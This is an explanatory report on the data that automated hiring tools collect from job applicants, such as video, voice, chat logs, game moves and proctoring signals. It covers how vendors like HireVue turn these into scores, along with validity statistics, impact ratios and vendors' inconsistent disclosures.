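# What automated hiring tools collect beyond the application: faces, voices, chats and gameplay

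## Hiring tools and the data they use

An automated hiring tool is software that collects, scores, ranks or filters information about job applicants, whether or not a person makes the final decision. A vendor builds the tool and an employer uses it. Early tools mostly handled application documents, such as résumés, cover letters, forms and certificates, which the applicant writes or chooses to submit. Many newer tools also take in video, speech, chat messages, moves in a game, signals from cheating-detection software, and profiles from elsewhere on the web.

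Employers have adopted more of these tools as the number of applications has grown. Online job boards such as Monster.com made it easy to apply for many jobs at once, so employers bought applicant tracking systems to store and sort the applications, according to *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), a study of hiring software for the research group Upturn. Employers had long used tests to screen applicants, and new ways of collecting and analyzing data made more advanced tests possible. *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (Lai and Hooley, 2025) reports an average of 140 applications for each graduate vacancy among British employers, up from 38 in 2002/03.

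### Where an applicant meets the tools

Rieke and Bogen divide hiring into sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection, and the British government's guide *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) uses the same stages. A single product often spans two stages.

Sourcing means finding candidates through advertisements, job boards or direct approaches. Data collection can start at this stage, before anyone has applied. In 2018 the recruiting product Entelo searched dozens of sources, including LinkedIn and public social media, and predicted which people were likely to change jobs. The chatbot Mya exchanged texts and emails with jobseekers before they had formally applied, extracted the key details from their replies, and used a simple decision tree either to pass them to a recruiter or to discourage them from applying.

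Many applicants get no further than screening. At this stage, chatbots ask qualifying questions, and applicants may also have to take a game-based assessment, a test presented as a game and scored on choices, errors and timing. Only some of these games resemble the job. *Know Your Digital Rights*, a guide for jobseekers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes one game for package handlers about stacking boxes by weight, and others in which the player inflates a balloon to win pretend money.

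At the interview stage, an applicant may have to record a video interview, answering preset questions on camera with no interviewer present. An AI interviewer also adapts its follow-up questions to the applicant's answers, in speech or text. Employers can use either to filter applicants well before anyone at the company meets them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment systems, separates the authority to run an interview from the authority to decide its outcome, since software can hold the whole conversation while a person makes the hiring decision.

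Selection covers the final choice, background checks and the offer. The data used at this stage may also come from outside the application. Rieke and Bogen describe Fama, a vendor that scanned public posts for signs of what it called toxic behavior.

They found that, across all the stages, tools rarely decide whom to hire but often reject applicants automatically. According to the ACLU, a sign of automated rejection is that it arrives within minutes or hours.

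### From a recording to a decision

In a hypothetical example, an applicant for a call-center job has to describe on camera a time when a customer was angry. The raw recording is the video file of the 90-second answer, including its sound.

Software then extracts features, which are numbers or categories, from the recording. A speech recognizer turns the sound into a transcript of 210 words, which gives a speech rate of 140 words a minute. Other programs might count the pauses, measure the pitch or note how often the applicant mentions the customer. These features do not yet measure the applicant's fitness for the job.

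A model then combines the features to make an inference, which is a claim about the person. It might estimate that a trained interviewer would give this applicant 3.4 out of 5 for "customer focus". The tool merges that estimate with those from the other questions into a single score, perhaps 62 out of 100. If the employer has set the pass mark at 65, the applicant is rejected, quite possibly without anyone having watched the video.

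According to Rieke and Bogen, HireVue's product in 2018 extracted facial expressions, eye contact, vocal signs of enthusiasm, word choice and the topics an applicant discussed, and related them to the employer's measures of workplace performance. It gave each applicant an "insight score" from 0 to 100, and employers could automatically advance applicants with high scores or reject those below a threshold.

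Data from games goes through the same steps. In one game by the vendor Pymetrics, red and green dots flashed and the player had to click on the red ones. The log of clicks was the raw recording, and reaction times and mistakes are the obvious features to compute from it. Pymetrics used the game to infer impulsivity, attention span and the ability to learn from mistakes. It then calculated, as a percentage, how closely the player's traits matched the profile the employer wanted. Players who scored below the employer's threshold were eliminated.

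An error early in this chain affects the final score. If the speech recognizer wrongly transcribes a candidate's accented speech, every feature that depends on the transcript is wrong too, but the score looks as precise as any other.

### Provided, observed, derived and inferred data

The OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data* describes a similar progression, using a scheme by Abrams (2014). The scheme sorts personal data by origin and rates how aware people tend to be of each kind. The ratings below are Abrams's and apply to data in general. This report adds the hiring examples.

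| Kind of data | How they arise | Example from hiring | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided | The person knowingly hands them over | The work history an applicant types to a chatbot | High |
| Observed | Software captures what the person does | The delay before each click in a game | Medium to low |
| Derived | Simple calculation or sorting of other data | Words per minute in a recorded answer | Medium to low |
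| Inferred | A statistical model estimates something new | A score for conscientiousness | Low |

A résumé consists almost entirely of provided data. A recorded interview combines provided and observed data, because the applicant provides the words of the answer while the camera also records their face, their pauses and the room behind them. The OECD adds another category, acquired data, for what an organization buys or otherwise obtains from third parties. A purchased profile of an applicant's social media is acquired data.

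### Training, testing and operational data

Vendors usually derive scoring rules like the one in the call-center example from training data, a collection of past examples, each labeled with the outcome the model learns to reproduce. For a recorded interview, the label might be a human interviewer's rating of the same answer, the speaker's score on a personality questionnaire, or the speaker's later performance at work. These outcomes are very different, and a vendor's claim that a tool "predicts success" can refer to any of them.

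Pymetrics first gathered game results from tens of thousands of people with no link to the employer, to establish baseline profiles. The employer's current staff then played the games, and the employer named its top performers by whatever measure it already used. Pymetrics used machine learning to find the traits that best separated those people from their colleagues. The "top performer" labels built the employer's judgment into the model, and that judgment may be poor. Rieke and Bogen cite a McKinsey finding that only 14% of executives believed they could tell their high performers from their low ones. The training examples may also not resemble the applicants the tool will score, because staff playing a game at their employer's request are in a different position from people who need the job.

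Labels that come from recruiters' behavior also have problems. Clicks and applications are plentiful, Zhao and Wei note, but are weak evidence of quality, and successful hires are informative but few and slow to arrive. A person who never applied may have been unsuitable or uninterested, or may never have seen the advertisement. A tool that agrees with recruiters may still be wrong, since recruiters disagree among themselves and may share a bias.

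Testing data are examples held back from training and used to check a tool's accuracy, validity or bias. Their make-up matters as much as their size. *Responsible AI in Recruitment* gives the example of an employer considering a transcription tool that, according to its supplier, gets 97% of words right for native English speakers. On sample recordings of both native and non-native speakers, the tool scores 95%. The employer buys it because its benchmark for human transcribers is 90%. But the average could hide a score below that benchmark for non-native speakers. If they spoke a fifth of the words, and the tool did get 97% right for native speakers, its score for non-native speakers would be 87%.

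Operational data are what the tool receives, produces and logs while it assesses real applicants: the recordings, features, scores, pass marks and rejections. Some vendors use these data to retrain the tool, which changes the scoring rule over time. Most of the custom-built assessments Rieke and Bogen looked at did not update themselves this way, so an outsider could examine a scoring rule that stayed the same. An auditor needs all three kinds of data, set out in a data inventory.

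### Validity and how to read a correlation

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports using a score to measure the stated quality or predict the stated outcome. It depends on how the score is used. The red-dot game could be a valid measure of reaction time and still not help an employer predict who will make a good accountant.

Validation studies mostly report their results as a correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1, scores and outcomes lie exactly on a rising straight line; at −1, they lie exactly on a falling one; at 0, they have no straight-line relation. It is easy to read too much into values in between. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in outcomes that goes along with variation in scores, so an *r* of 0.3 accounts for 9% of it.

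The correlation can also be expressed as how often an applicant who scores in the top half would also be in the top half for job performance. With no correlation, the rate is 50%. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, it is about 53% for an *r* of 0.1, 60% for 0.3 and 67% for 0.5. A rate of 60% may be very useful to an employer hiring thousands of people, but it is weak evidence about any one applicant who falls below the pass mark.

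The meaning of a correlation depends on what the tool's score was compared with and who was in the sample. An *r* of 0.6 with interviewers' ratings means that the tool reproduces those ratings fairly well, but it doesn't show whether the interviewers could pick good workers. Employers learn about job performance only from the people they hired, whose scores tend to fall within a narrower range than those of the whole pool. This usually makes the correlation smaller than it would be among all applicants.

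A feature can also correlate with performance by chance. If a vendor computes 1,000 features for 100 employees and none is related to performance, about 50 will still show a correlation stronger than 0.2, whether positive or negative. Rieke and Bogen mention a résumé-screening company whose model treated the name Jared and high-school lacrosse as strong signs of success. Because machine learning can tie nearly any test to some aspect of job performance, they doubt that American validation rules should give correlations as much weight as they do. A correlation that holds up in fresh testing data is much better evidence than one from the training data, but it still does not show that the feature is relevant to the work.

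### The impact ratio

A tool can predict well and still turn away one group far more often than another. The usual measure of this is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 60 of 100 men and 36 of 80 women pass a screening game, their selection rates are 60% and 45%, and the impact ratio for women is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75.

Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, in which US federal agencies said they would generally regard such a ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that an apparently neutral practice works against a protected group. The game in the example has a ratio below 0.8, but the ratio would have been 0.81 if three more women had passed. With numbers this small, a few people can change the result.

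An employer can also miss a disparity by applying the rule to each stage separately. If women pass each of three successive stages at 0.9 times the men's rate, every stage meets the rule's threshold, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which falls below it.

### How common the tools are

Lai and Hooley asked British employers of students about each hiring method separately. Of 124 employers, 52% used recorded video interviews in the 2024/25 season, 44% screened CVs and 15% used game-based assessments. The list of methods did not include chatbots or AI interviewers. The Institute of Student Employers, which commissioned the survey, has since covered the 2025/26 season.

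Among employers that recorded interviews, 73% left the scoring entirely to people and 21% combined people with a system. Another 3% relied entirely on automation, which Lai and Hooley define as preset rules, and 3% entirely on AI, which they define as systems that learn from data. Software played some part in scoring recorded interviews at roughly one in seven of all the employers surveyed. Scoring was more automated for games, where half of the employers using them left it to people and 15% left it to AI. Only about 19 employers used games, so that 15% is about three employers.

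Figures from broader surveys are much higher and vary much more. SHRM, the American association for human-resources professionals, surveyed its panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 27% reported AI use in recruiting. (The text gives the sample as 1,908 people, but the methodology note gives 1,722; the results are unweighted.) A few months later, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reported 79% from a poll of 1,000 hiring managers by Resume Genius, a résumé-building company. *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* (O'Bannon, 2026) drew on a similar poll by MyPerfectResume, another résumé-building company.

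Much of the gap probably comes from differences in who answered and what counted as use. The Resume Genius question covered AI anywhere in hiring or recruiting, and the uses SHRM found most common included résumé parsing, interview scheduling and placing job advertisements. A company that uses AI only for those tasks counts as an adopter in such surveys, so figures like 79% don't show how many applicants have had a face, a voice or a game scored by software.

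## What vendors say they collect

A hiring-tool vendor's privacy notice may not cover applicants. HireVue's *Privacy Notice* (2025) applies to people who visit the company's website or buy its services. HireVue's contracts with employers govern the data of people who interview through it, and the company refers applicants' questions to the employer. This arrangement follows from EU and UK data-protection law, under which the employer is the "controller" that decides why and how to use the data. HireVue regards itself as a "processor" that follows the employer's instructions.

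Vendors describe the data they collect from applicants in technical statements for customers and regulators, guides for corporate buyers, and help pages for recruiters and applicants. HireVue, which has hosted more than 40 million video interviews, has published all three kinds. These documents are a company's account of its own product, and some contradict each other.

In its *AI Readiness Guide*, written in 2026 for corporate buyers, HireVue lists video and audio responses, transcripts, game results, response times and the profile information that applicants submit. An older HireVue notice adds technical data that the service collects automatically, such as IP addresses, device identifiers and the pages an applicant views. Some employers also publish lists. The accounting firm EY (2025) tells applicants that the interview tool may process their voice, image, test results, IP address and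 anything else they disclose while talking.

### Faces on video

A video usually has 25 or 30 still images, or frames, per second, and software that analyzes faces processes them one at a time. A detector finds the face and crops the image to it. Another program then places landmarks, which are points such as the corners of the eyes, the edges of the lips and the tip of the nose. Each landmark has two coordinates, so a common set of 68 gives 136 numbers per frame.

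The software estimates muscle movements from the landmarks and the texture of the skin. Lip corners that rise and spread suggest a smile, and brows that drop and draw together suggest a frown. It usually rates the intensity of each movement in every frame. It also needs the position of the iris and the angle of the head to estimate gaze. Gaze is easy to misread on a webcam because an applicant reading the question on the screen is not looking into the lens.

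Answers differ in length, so a tool typically condenses the measurements from each video frame into features that summarize the whole answer, such as the average intensity of smiling or the share of frames with a furrowed brow. A scoring model then infers qualities such as "enthusiasm" or "confidence" from those features.

Some vendors still analyze video of applicants. Voxaris, a small vendor with an AI interviewer, says in its *Biometric Information Policy* (2026) that software processes the video during the interview to produce qualitative observations about the applicant. Voxaris also transcribes, scores and keeps the audio.

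### Voices and transcripts

A computer records speech by measuring the microphone signal thousands of times a second, commonly 16,000. Software splits the signal into short windows, often about 25 milliseconds long, and computes features for each. It calculates loudness from the size of the sound wave and pitch from how often the wave repeats, so a voice whose wave repeats 120 times a second has a pitch of 120 hertz. The software counts a run of windows below some loudness threshold as a pause, so background noise can hide pauses and a poor microphone can create false ones.

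Some tools combine these features with a transcript, and others score the transcript alone. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes a text-only system with three stages.

In the first stage, software from the company Rev.ai transcribes the answer. Rev.ai trained the software on more than 50,000 hours of human-transcribed speech.

A language model then converts the transcript into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Together the numbers represent meaning, though no single one stands for anything as simple as "mentions teamwork". Answers with similar content get similar lists even when they use different words. HireVue illustrates this with the word "green", which gets similar numbers in sentences about a green car and green grass, and different ones in a sentence about a green initiative to cut carbon emissions. HireVue adapted its model from RoBERTa, an openly available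 model from Facebook, and made 19 versions, one for each quality it measures, such as adaptability or communication.

The last stage is a regression, which in outline multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈

The weights come from training data. HireVue had about 60 trained raters mark recorded answers on a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert", with two or three raters for each answer. It then chose weights that brought the tool's scores close to the raters' marks, while penalizing weights that fitted the training examples too closely and weights that produced score gaps between demographic groups. The label is therefore a human rating of the same answer. HireVue reports an average correlation of 0.69 with those ratings, not with performance at work. (It gives 99,411 both as the number of ratings and as the number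 of rated answers, though each answer had more than one rater.)

To compute the penalty for group differences, HireVue needs to know the gender, race and age group of the people in its training data, even though the tool ignores those facts when it scores an applicant. The company says it never collects dates of birth, but it reports in its guide that 15% of the people in its latest rating study were over 40. It must have had their ages in some other form.

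A transcript also retains some traces of how a person speaks. HireVue says its scoring does not consider accent or dialect, because the scoring model receives only text. But a transcript keeps a dialect's grammar and vocabulary, and an accent can change which words the speech recognizer outputs. In HireVue's own tests, Rev.ai got 7% to 10% of words wrong for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, compared with 15% to 30% for competing services. A HireVue help page lists very strong accents, background noise and low volume as common causes of transcripts too poor to score. Under the 2025 statement, a person reviews answers that are unclear or too short.

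### A 90-second answer in numbers

Suppose an applicant who speaks at 150 words a minute records a 90-second video answer at 30 frames a second, with sound sampled 16,000 times a second. A program could then rate 17 facial movements in every frame.

| Material | Amount | What a transcript-only tool does with it when scoring | What may stay in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 90 × 30 = 2,700 | Discards them | The whole video |
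| Facial measures | 2,700 × 17 = 45,900 | Never computes them | Nothing, but anyone with the video can compute them later |
| Sound samples | 90 × 16,000 = 1.44 million | Transcribes them, then discards them | The whole soundtrack |
| Words | 90 × 150 ÷ 60 = 225 | Scores them | The transcript |

HireVue's system converts the 225 words into 768 numbers for each quality it scores, then uses those numbers to calculate the score. If speech recognition has a 10% error rate, 22 or 23 of those words will be wrong. Nothing in the recording besides the words affects the score, but the vendor or employer may keep all of it. HireVue recommends that employers keep applicants' data for two years, and it retains the raw data so that it can rescore interviews after a fault. Recruiters can also watch the video, so an applicant's face may still influence the person who decides.

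An employer can prevent this by not recording video, in which case the 2,700 frames in the example would never exist. In 2020 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles hiring policy for the federal government, tested HireVue's recorded interviews with the camera disabled. According to OPM's *Privacy Impact Assessment for USA Hire* (2020), subject-matter experts listened to and judged the answers, and no software looked for patterns. OPM still had to keep the audio for two years after the hiring round closed, or until any lawsuit over it had ended.

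### How HireVue stopped scoring faces

HireVue's scores once depended on much more than the interview transcript. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, filed a complaint about the company with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company had said that it collected "tens of thousands of data points" from each interview and that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of an applicant's score. EPIC also accused HireVue of falsely denying that it used facial recognition, a term EPIC applied to any analysis of facial geometry, including software that classifies expressions without identifying anyone.

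HireVue removed visual analysis from new assessments in March 2020, SHRM reported, and publicized the change on January 12, 2021, together with the results of an outside audit. In its press release, HireVue (2021) said that language software had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added significant value. HireVue's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), wrote in *Industry leadership* that for most jobs visual analysis correlated far less with performance than the other parts of the assessment did. The chief executive, Kevin Parker, cited the public reaction, saying in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that the feature was adding some value for customers "but it wasn't worth the concern".

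The best-known figures for the value of nonverbal data come from Kahn's (2021) interview with Zuloaga in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*. Nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. These are HireVue's own numbers, and the article does not define "predictive power" or say whether "nonverbal" included the voice.

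These figures measure how much facial expressions add to a model's accuracy, while the 10% to 30% in EPIC's complaint refers to their share of an applicant's score, so both can be true. Suppose that applicants who smile more also choose warmer words. A model with both kinds of data might give smiling a fifth of the weight and still predict almost as well without it, because the words carry the same information. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely". If that is right, facial expressions could have changed individual applicants' scores considerably while adding very little to the model's overall accuracy.

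HireVue continued to score voices for a while. EPIC (2021) noted that the company would still analyze speech and intonation. In February 2021, Zuloaga told SHRM that pauses and tone were small factors, which HireVue was reviewing for bias. In a March 2022 summary, HireVue (2022) stated that its tools did not assess any visual or audio aspects of an interview, including tone of voice.

HireVue states on its current website, in *Artificial Intelligence + Hiring*, that its video assessments evaluate applicants using only the transcript, not facial, video or audio data. The company now also sells an AI interviewer that can test an applicant's English, and according to its buyer's guide, this test scores fluency and pronunciation. HireVue says none of its products analyze facial expressions or emotions, but whether it scores an applicant's voice depends on which product the employer has bought.

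### Chats and AI interviewers

Chat software normally records the time of each message as well as its text, so the log shows how long an applicant took to reply and, if they gave up, which question they stopped at. A scripted chatbot compares each reply with a list of accepted answers. For example, if the job requires a driving license and the applicant answers "no" when asked whether they have one, the chatbot ends the conversation.

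Language models can also grade open answers. The tool sends the model a question, the applicant's answer and a description of what a good answer contains, and the model returns a grade. The wording of those instructions is part of the scoring rule, like the weights in a regression.

The recruitment platform micro1 uses a language model to interview applicants aloud. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), which has two co-authors from micro1, describes the process. The system first turns the employer's job description into a list of skills and an interview plan. It then asks an opening question about each skill and follow-up questions based on the applicant's answers. The conversation takes 30 to 40 minutes, and technical jobs add a short coding task.

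Afterwards, a language model uses the transcript and the code to rate each skill on a four-step scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". The recruiter gets these ratings, an overall score from 0 to 100, a score from automated monitoring for cheating, and a link to the video and transcript. Recruiters mostly don't open the link. The model's instructions and the method of combining its ratings are proprietary.

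Follow-up questions depend on the applicant's answers, so two applicants for the same job can face different questions, and checking a grade requires a record of both sides of the conversation. Unfinished interviews also leave data. Aka and colleagues compared applicants who completed the interview with those who dropped out, using data the platform already had on both.

A single conversation may pass through several companies. When an applicant talks to HireVue's AI interviewer, HireVue sends the audio to ElevenLabs for transcription. OpenAI receives the transcript and the job description, and its models write the questions and summaries. Speechace receives the audio and the transcript to score the applicant's English. HireVue states that none of these companies trains models on the data. HireVue's recruiting chatbot uses Anthropic's Claude inside HireVue's own cloud account, and HireVue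 says Anthropic receives no data from it.

### Games

The raw recording of a game is a list of events. For each round, it might include what appeared on the screen, what the player chose, whether that choice was right and how many milliseconds the player took to make it. Some games also record the pointer's path between clicks.

Suppose a player completes 60 rounds of a reaction game and makes six mistakes, an error rate of 10%. The median reaction time is 420 milliseconds overall but 510 in the rounds just after a mistake. The tool can use the difference, a 90-millisecond slowdown after errors, as a third feature. A vendor might interpret the slowdown as caution or as learning from mistakes, but the log would look the same if the player had been annoyed.

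HireVue's games get harder when the player completes a level and easier when the player fails one. HireVue names fairly coarse inputs for its scoring model, including the ratio of levels won to levels lost, the number of levels played, the answers chosen and the highest level completed. The buyer's guide mentions response timing among the data HireVue collects, but neither document makes clear whether timing affects a game's score.

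To train the model for its cognitive games, HireVue had hundreds of people play them and take conventional cognitive ability tests. It then used regression to find which patterns of play went with high test scores, so the games serve as a substitute for those tests. Another HireVue game, Portrait, uses pictures and adjectives to measure five personality traits, including conscientiousness and extraversion.

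### Monitoring for cheating and impersonation

Tools that score only words may still collect faces, room noise and browser activity to catch cheating. HireVue's *The integrity layer that helps identify cheating in the hiring process* advertises snapshots of the applicant, location signals, "ambient analysis" and alerts when the applicant leaves the browser window. The snapshots let a recruiter check at a glance that the same person is present throughout, according to HireVue's *Mitigating cheating and enhancing candidate experience in the era of AI*.

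The vendor Interviewer.AI has published its thresholds. Harper's *Interview Fraud & Security Checklist* lists eight checks, most with green, yellow and red results.

| Check | Data it needs | What triggers a red flag |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's voices | Sound | A third party speaks during an answer |
| Gaze | Video | The applicant looks toward the camera for less than 50% of an answer |
| AI-written answers | The answer's content | Strong signs of AI in one or more answers |
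| Lip movements | Video and sound | Lips and sound clearly out of step |
| Identity | Identity document and video | A face-match score below 70% |
| Missing speech | Sound | No voice in one or more answers |
| Tab switching | Browser events | Repeated switching |
| Pasting | Browser events | A significant amount of pasted text |

An applicant who spent 46 seconds of a 90-second answer looking at notes, or at the ceiling to think, would get a red flag for gaze. Harper cautions that people look away for many reasons and that recruiters should consider this signal together with the others.

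Face matching typically works much like text comparison. A program converts the photograph on the document and the face in the video into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The score is a measure of similarity, so 70% does not necessarily mean a 70% chance that the two images show the same person. The vendor has to choose the minimum score that counts as a match. A higher threshold catches more impostors, but it also flags more honest applicants who have aged or grown a beard since the photograph was taken.

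According to Harper, none of the eight checks affects the interview score, the ranking or the recommendation. But an employer may disqualify an applicant after confirming fraud or a breach of its rules, so an applicant's gaze can contribute to a rejection even though it doesn't affect the score.

Monitoring is also common in coding tests. HackerRank's *Interview Integrity Signals* describes alerts for repeated pasting, tab switching and window resizing. Codility's *Live Proctoring Signals in Interviews* lists events, including attempts to copy the task text, that are shown live to the interviewer but not to the applicant. Sova Assessment's *Understanding flags and incidents* describes flags for several IP addresses, a change of device or unusually fast answers. It also lists possible innocent explanations, such as a switch from Wi-Fi to a mobile connection.

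### Profiles from other sites

The remaining source of data is people's public posts and profiles, which tools can collect without asking the applicant for anything. Entelo and Fama, which Rieke and Bogen described in 2018, gathered them from across the web.

A tool that collects data from online profiles first has to identify which accounts belong to the applicant, usually by comparing names, email addresses, employers and locations. It then copies job titles, dates, skills or posts into standard fields, and a model may infer more from them, such as skills the person never listed or the likelihood of a job change. A mistake in matching accounts carries through to the later steps, so the tool may credit the applicant with the posts of someone who has the same name. Even a correct match can produce conflicting data. If the applicant's form gives 2023 as the end of a job and an old online profile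 gives 2022, the tool needs a rule for choosing between them, and the applicant may never learn of the discrepancy.

HireVue's documents give little sign that it collects data about applicants from other sources. The only profile information it lists is what applicants submit, and the company says it trains its assessments on its own data and obtains none from third parties. OPM's 2020 pilot also used no commercial or publicly available data. An employer can still combine an interview tool with another vendor's profiles. Applicants have sued one vendor, Eightfold, over how it compiles information about them.

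### Eighteen vendors in 2019

The broadest comparison of vendors' claims is now mostly of historical interest. For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) searched the websites of companies that sold algorithmic assessments, including their white papers and webinars, in April 2019. They started with 322 recruiting companies and removed those without an English-language site and those that did not assess applicants at the screening stage, which left 45. They then excluded 22 that had no obvious predictive technology or no explicit assessment and five that disclosed too little to classify, which left 18.

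Eleven of the 18 vendors used questions, six analyzed video and six used games, and some offered more than one of these. Eight built assessments from data on the client's past and current employees, and generally let the client choose the outcome to predict, such as sales, performance reviews or how long people stayed. 8 and Above claimed to profile more than 60 traits from a 30-second video, and Pymetrics advertised "millions of data points" for each applicant. Thirteen of the 18 vendors gave no information about validation.

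Raghavan and colleagues also noted that vendors often bought facial analysis from specialists such as Affectiva because it was expensive to build. This left the vendors unable to audit it thoroughly. Such a vendor may not know exactly what its own tool measures.

The sample covered only part of the industry. It excluded companies that only scraped profiles from other sites, and it predates interviewers that run on large language models. HireVue, one of the six that analyzed video, has since stopped scoring faces. Raghavan and colleagues acknowledged that their method is limited because vendors choose what to publish on their websites and may be doing more than they disclose.

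### What "not scored" leaves open

Vendors' documents are most precise about what goes into a score, because critics have asked about that. A vendor that says its tool does not score faces may still record them, store them for years, show them to recruiters, check them against an identity card or use them to train another model. Vendors need to say separately whether they do each of these things.

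Old pages also remain online after a product has changed. HireVue tells employers on one undated help page that its assessment analyzes about 25,000 data points, including voice tone, facial expressions, eye movements and speech rate. Another version of the page includes the same figure but adds that "only language-based data is scored". The second version is evidently newer, since it fits the company's later statements, but an employer or applicant who found only the first would misunderstand the product.

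Retention periods are also hard to determine. On a page for applicants, HireVue promises to keep recordings for no more than three years. The 2025 statement recommends two years but leaves the period to the employer's policy, so an applicant has to ask each employer.

HireVue's statements about training are the hardest to reconcile. On its page for applicants, it says that recordings are "used only to transcribe your responses". In its buyer's guide, it says that it trained its scoring models on special rating studies and does not use live applicants' data to retrain them "in real time". Elsewhere in the guide, it says that live data "can be used to train future versions of scoring models". The guide's two statements are consistent if HireVue freezes each model while it is in use and uses applicants' data to train the next one. The promise to applicants would also hold if the company trained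 only on transcripts, but HireVue does not say whether it does this.

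## How recordings, chats and gameplay differ from submitted documents

Interviewers judged applicants by voice and manner long before software did, and a résumé has always been an indirect guide to how someone will work. *New Talent Signals* (Chamorro-Premuzic, Winsborough and colleagues, 2016) treats most of the newer tools as digital versions of older methods. It matches recorded interviews with ordinary ones, LinkedIn profiles with résumés and letters of recommendation, and games with situational judgment tests, which describe a problem at work and ask what the applicant would do. Critics see a sharper break, and some compare the analysis of faces and voices to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.

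### One claim in four forms

Suppose an applicant for a supervisor's job once led a team of five. The employer could try to learn this in four ways.

| Form | What the employer receives | What comes with it | How the employer could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé line | "Led a team of five" | Technical data from the online application | Ask the previous employer |
| Chat answer | "Five, for two years" | Reply times | Ask the previous employer |
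| Video answer | An account of settling a dispute over shifts | Face, accent, pauses, the room | Ask the previous employer about the dispute |
| Game score | "Leadership: 71 out of 100" | A log of every move | Retest the applicant, or study whether high scorers lead well |

An applicant whose résumé says they "led" a team of five may have set the team's pay or only chaired its weekly meeting. A chatbot can ask which. A detailed video answer is better evidence still, because details are harder to invent and a referee can confirm them. That advantage comes from what the applicant says, so a tool that scores "confidence" only from pitch and gaze might give the same score to an answer unrelated to the question.

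The game score is based on the vendor's belief about what certain moves indicate, not on a claim the applicant made, so a player who has never led anyone could score higher than an excellent team leader.

### Who controls the data

An applicant decides what to put in a résumé, but an interview camera also records things the applicant didn't choose to present. In a game, the player chooses every move without knowing how it will count. *New Ways to Gauge Talent and Potential*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, says such tests are more enjoyable to take but have a catch, which is that algorithms mine the player's choices and behavior to judge suitability.

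In *The effects of predictor method factors on selection outcomes*, the psychologists Lievens and Sackett (2017) review methods that directly evaluate a candidate's responses, and leave out those that infer something indirectly, for example from reaction times or from the skin's electrical activity during an interview. By that test, a game belongs with exams if it is scored on right answers rather than on hesitation.

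Applicants can also reveal data they never meant to provide when they submit documents. According to Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues, the analytics company Evolv found that people who applied using Firefox or Chrome stayed in their jobs longer and performed better than those who used Internet Explorer or Safari. Evolv guessed that this was because installing a different browser takes initiative.

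That week of editing still helps the applicant, who can show the résumé to a friend and leave out a job that ended badly. Applicants can revise a chat message only before they send it. If the employer allows retakes, they can pick the better of two videos but can't edit out a stammer. They rarely see the logs of the games they play.

This data is harder to withhold because refusing the camera may mean giving up the job. Applicants may not know that software is scoring them. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury wrote in *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (2022) that companies had no obligation to disclose their use of hiring tools. Illinois, however, already required some disclosure for AI-scored video interviews. Employers can return some control to applicants, as OPM did when it disabled the camera.

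### Bodies and surroundings

A résumé may reveal more than the applicant intends. A name can suggest ethnicity or gender, a graduation year indicates approximate age, and a gap may reflect illness or childcare. *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022) recounts how Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that had penalized women based on proxies for gender in their résumés.

A recruiter can delete the name and the year from a document, but removing an accent from a recording is much harder. Video of a face shows apparent age, skin color and some disabilities in every frame. A game captures less, but a player with a tremor may click late in every round, and the log would not record the reason. Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about the new methods, still consider them "extremely likely" to identify a person's ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation.

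What applicants wear and what is behind them can also change their scores. In February 2021, journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested a video tool from the vendor Retorio that infers personality. Drage and Mackereth report that glasses lowered an actor's score for conscientiousness, a headscarf lowered the score for neuroticism, and a bookshelf or art on the wall made one test subject seem far more conscientious. They accept that the trial did not prove racial bias. The results still cast doubt on the tool, because conscientiousness is supposed to be a lasting trait and shouldn't change with the background of a video.

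Software that scores résumés may have a milder form of this problem. Sloane and colleagues suggest checking whether the personality the software infers changes with the résumé's file type. However, the burden on applicants is very different, because someone without a computer at home can send a résumé from a public library but may not find a quiet, well-lit place there to record an interview.

### Checking, disputing and identifying

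A former employer can confirm a job title whether the applicant typed it or said it on camera. Whether a statement can be checked depends on what type of statement it is. If a transcript has "a team of nine" where the applicant said "five", playing the recording will show the error, provided that the applicant can get both the recording and the transcript. But if the tool rates the same applicant's conscientiousness at 40, no record exists to compare the number with. The applicant might show that the score varies when it shouldn't, but could not show what the correct score is.

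Inferences from documents are just as hard to dispute. Humantic, a product that Sloane and colleagues examined, profiled an applicant's personality from a résumé, a LinkedIn page and a Twitter account. The applicant could correct every date in them and still have no way to contest the profile. A coding exercise, by contrast, leaves a program that anyone can run again.

Software can also use recordings of faces and voices to recognize the same person years later. After a leak, a jobseeker can change the phone number on a résumé but not the face in a recording. The risk exists even if the hiring tool stored the video but scored only the words. A photograph on a résumé creates some of the same risk, and a game log creates very little unless monitoring software has added snapshots of the player.

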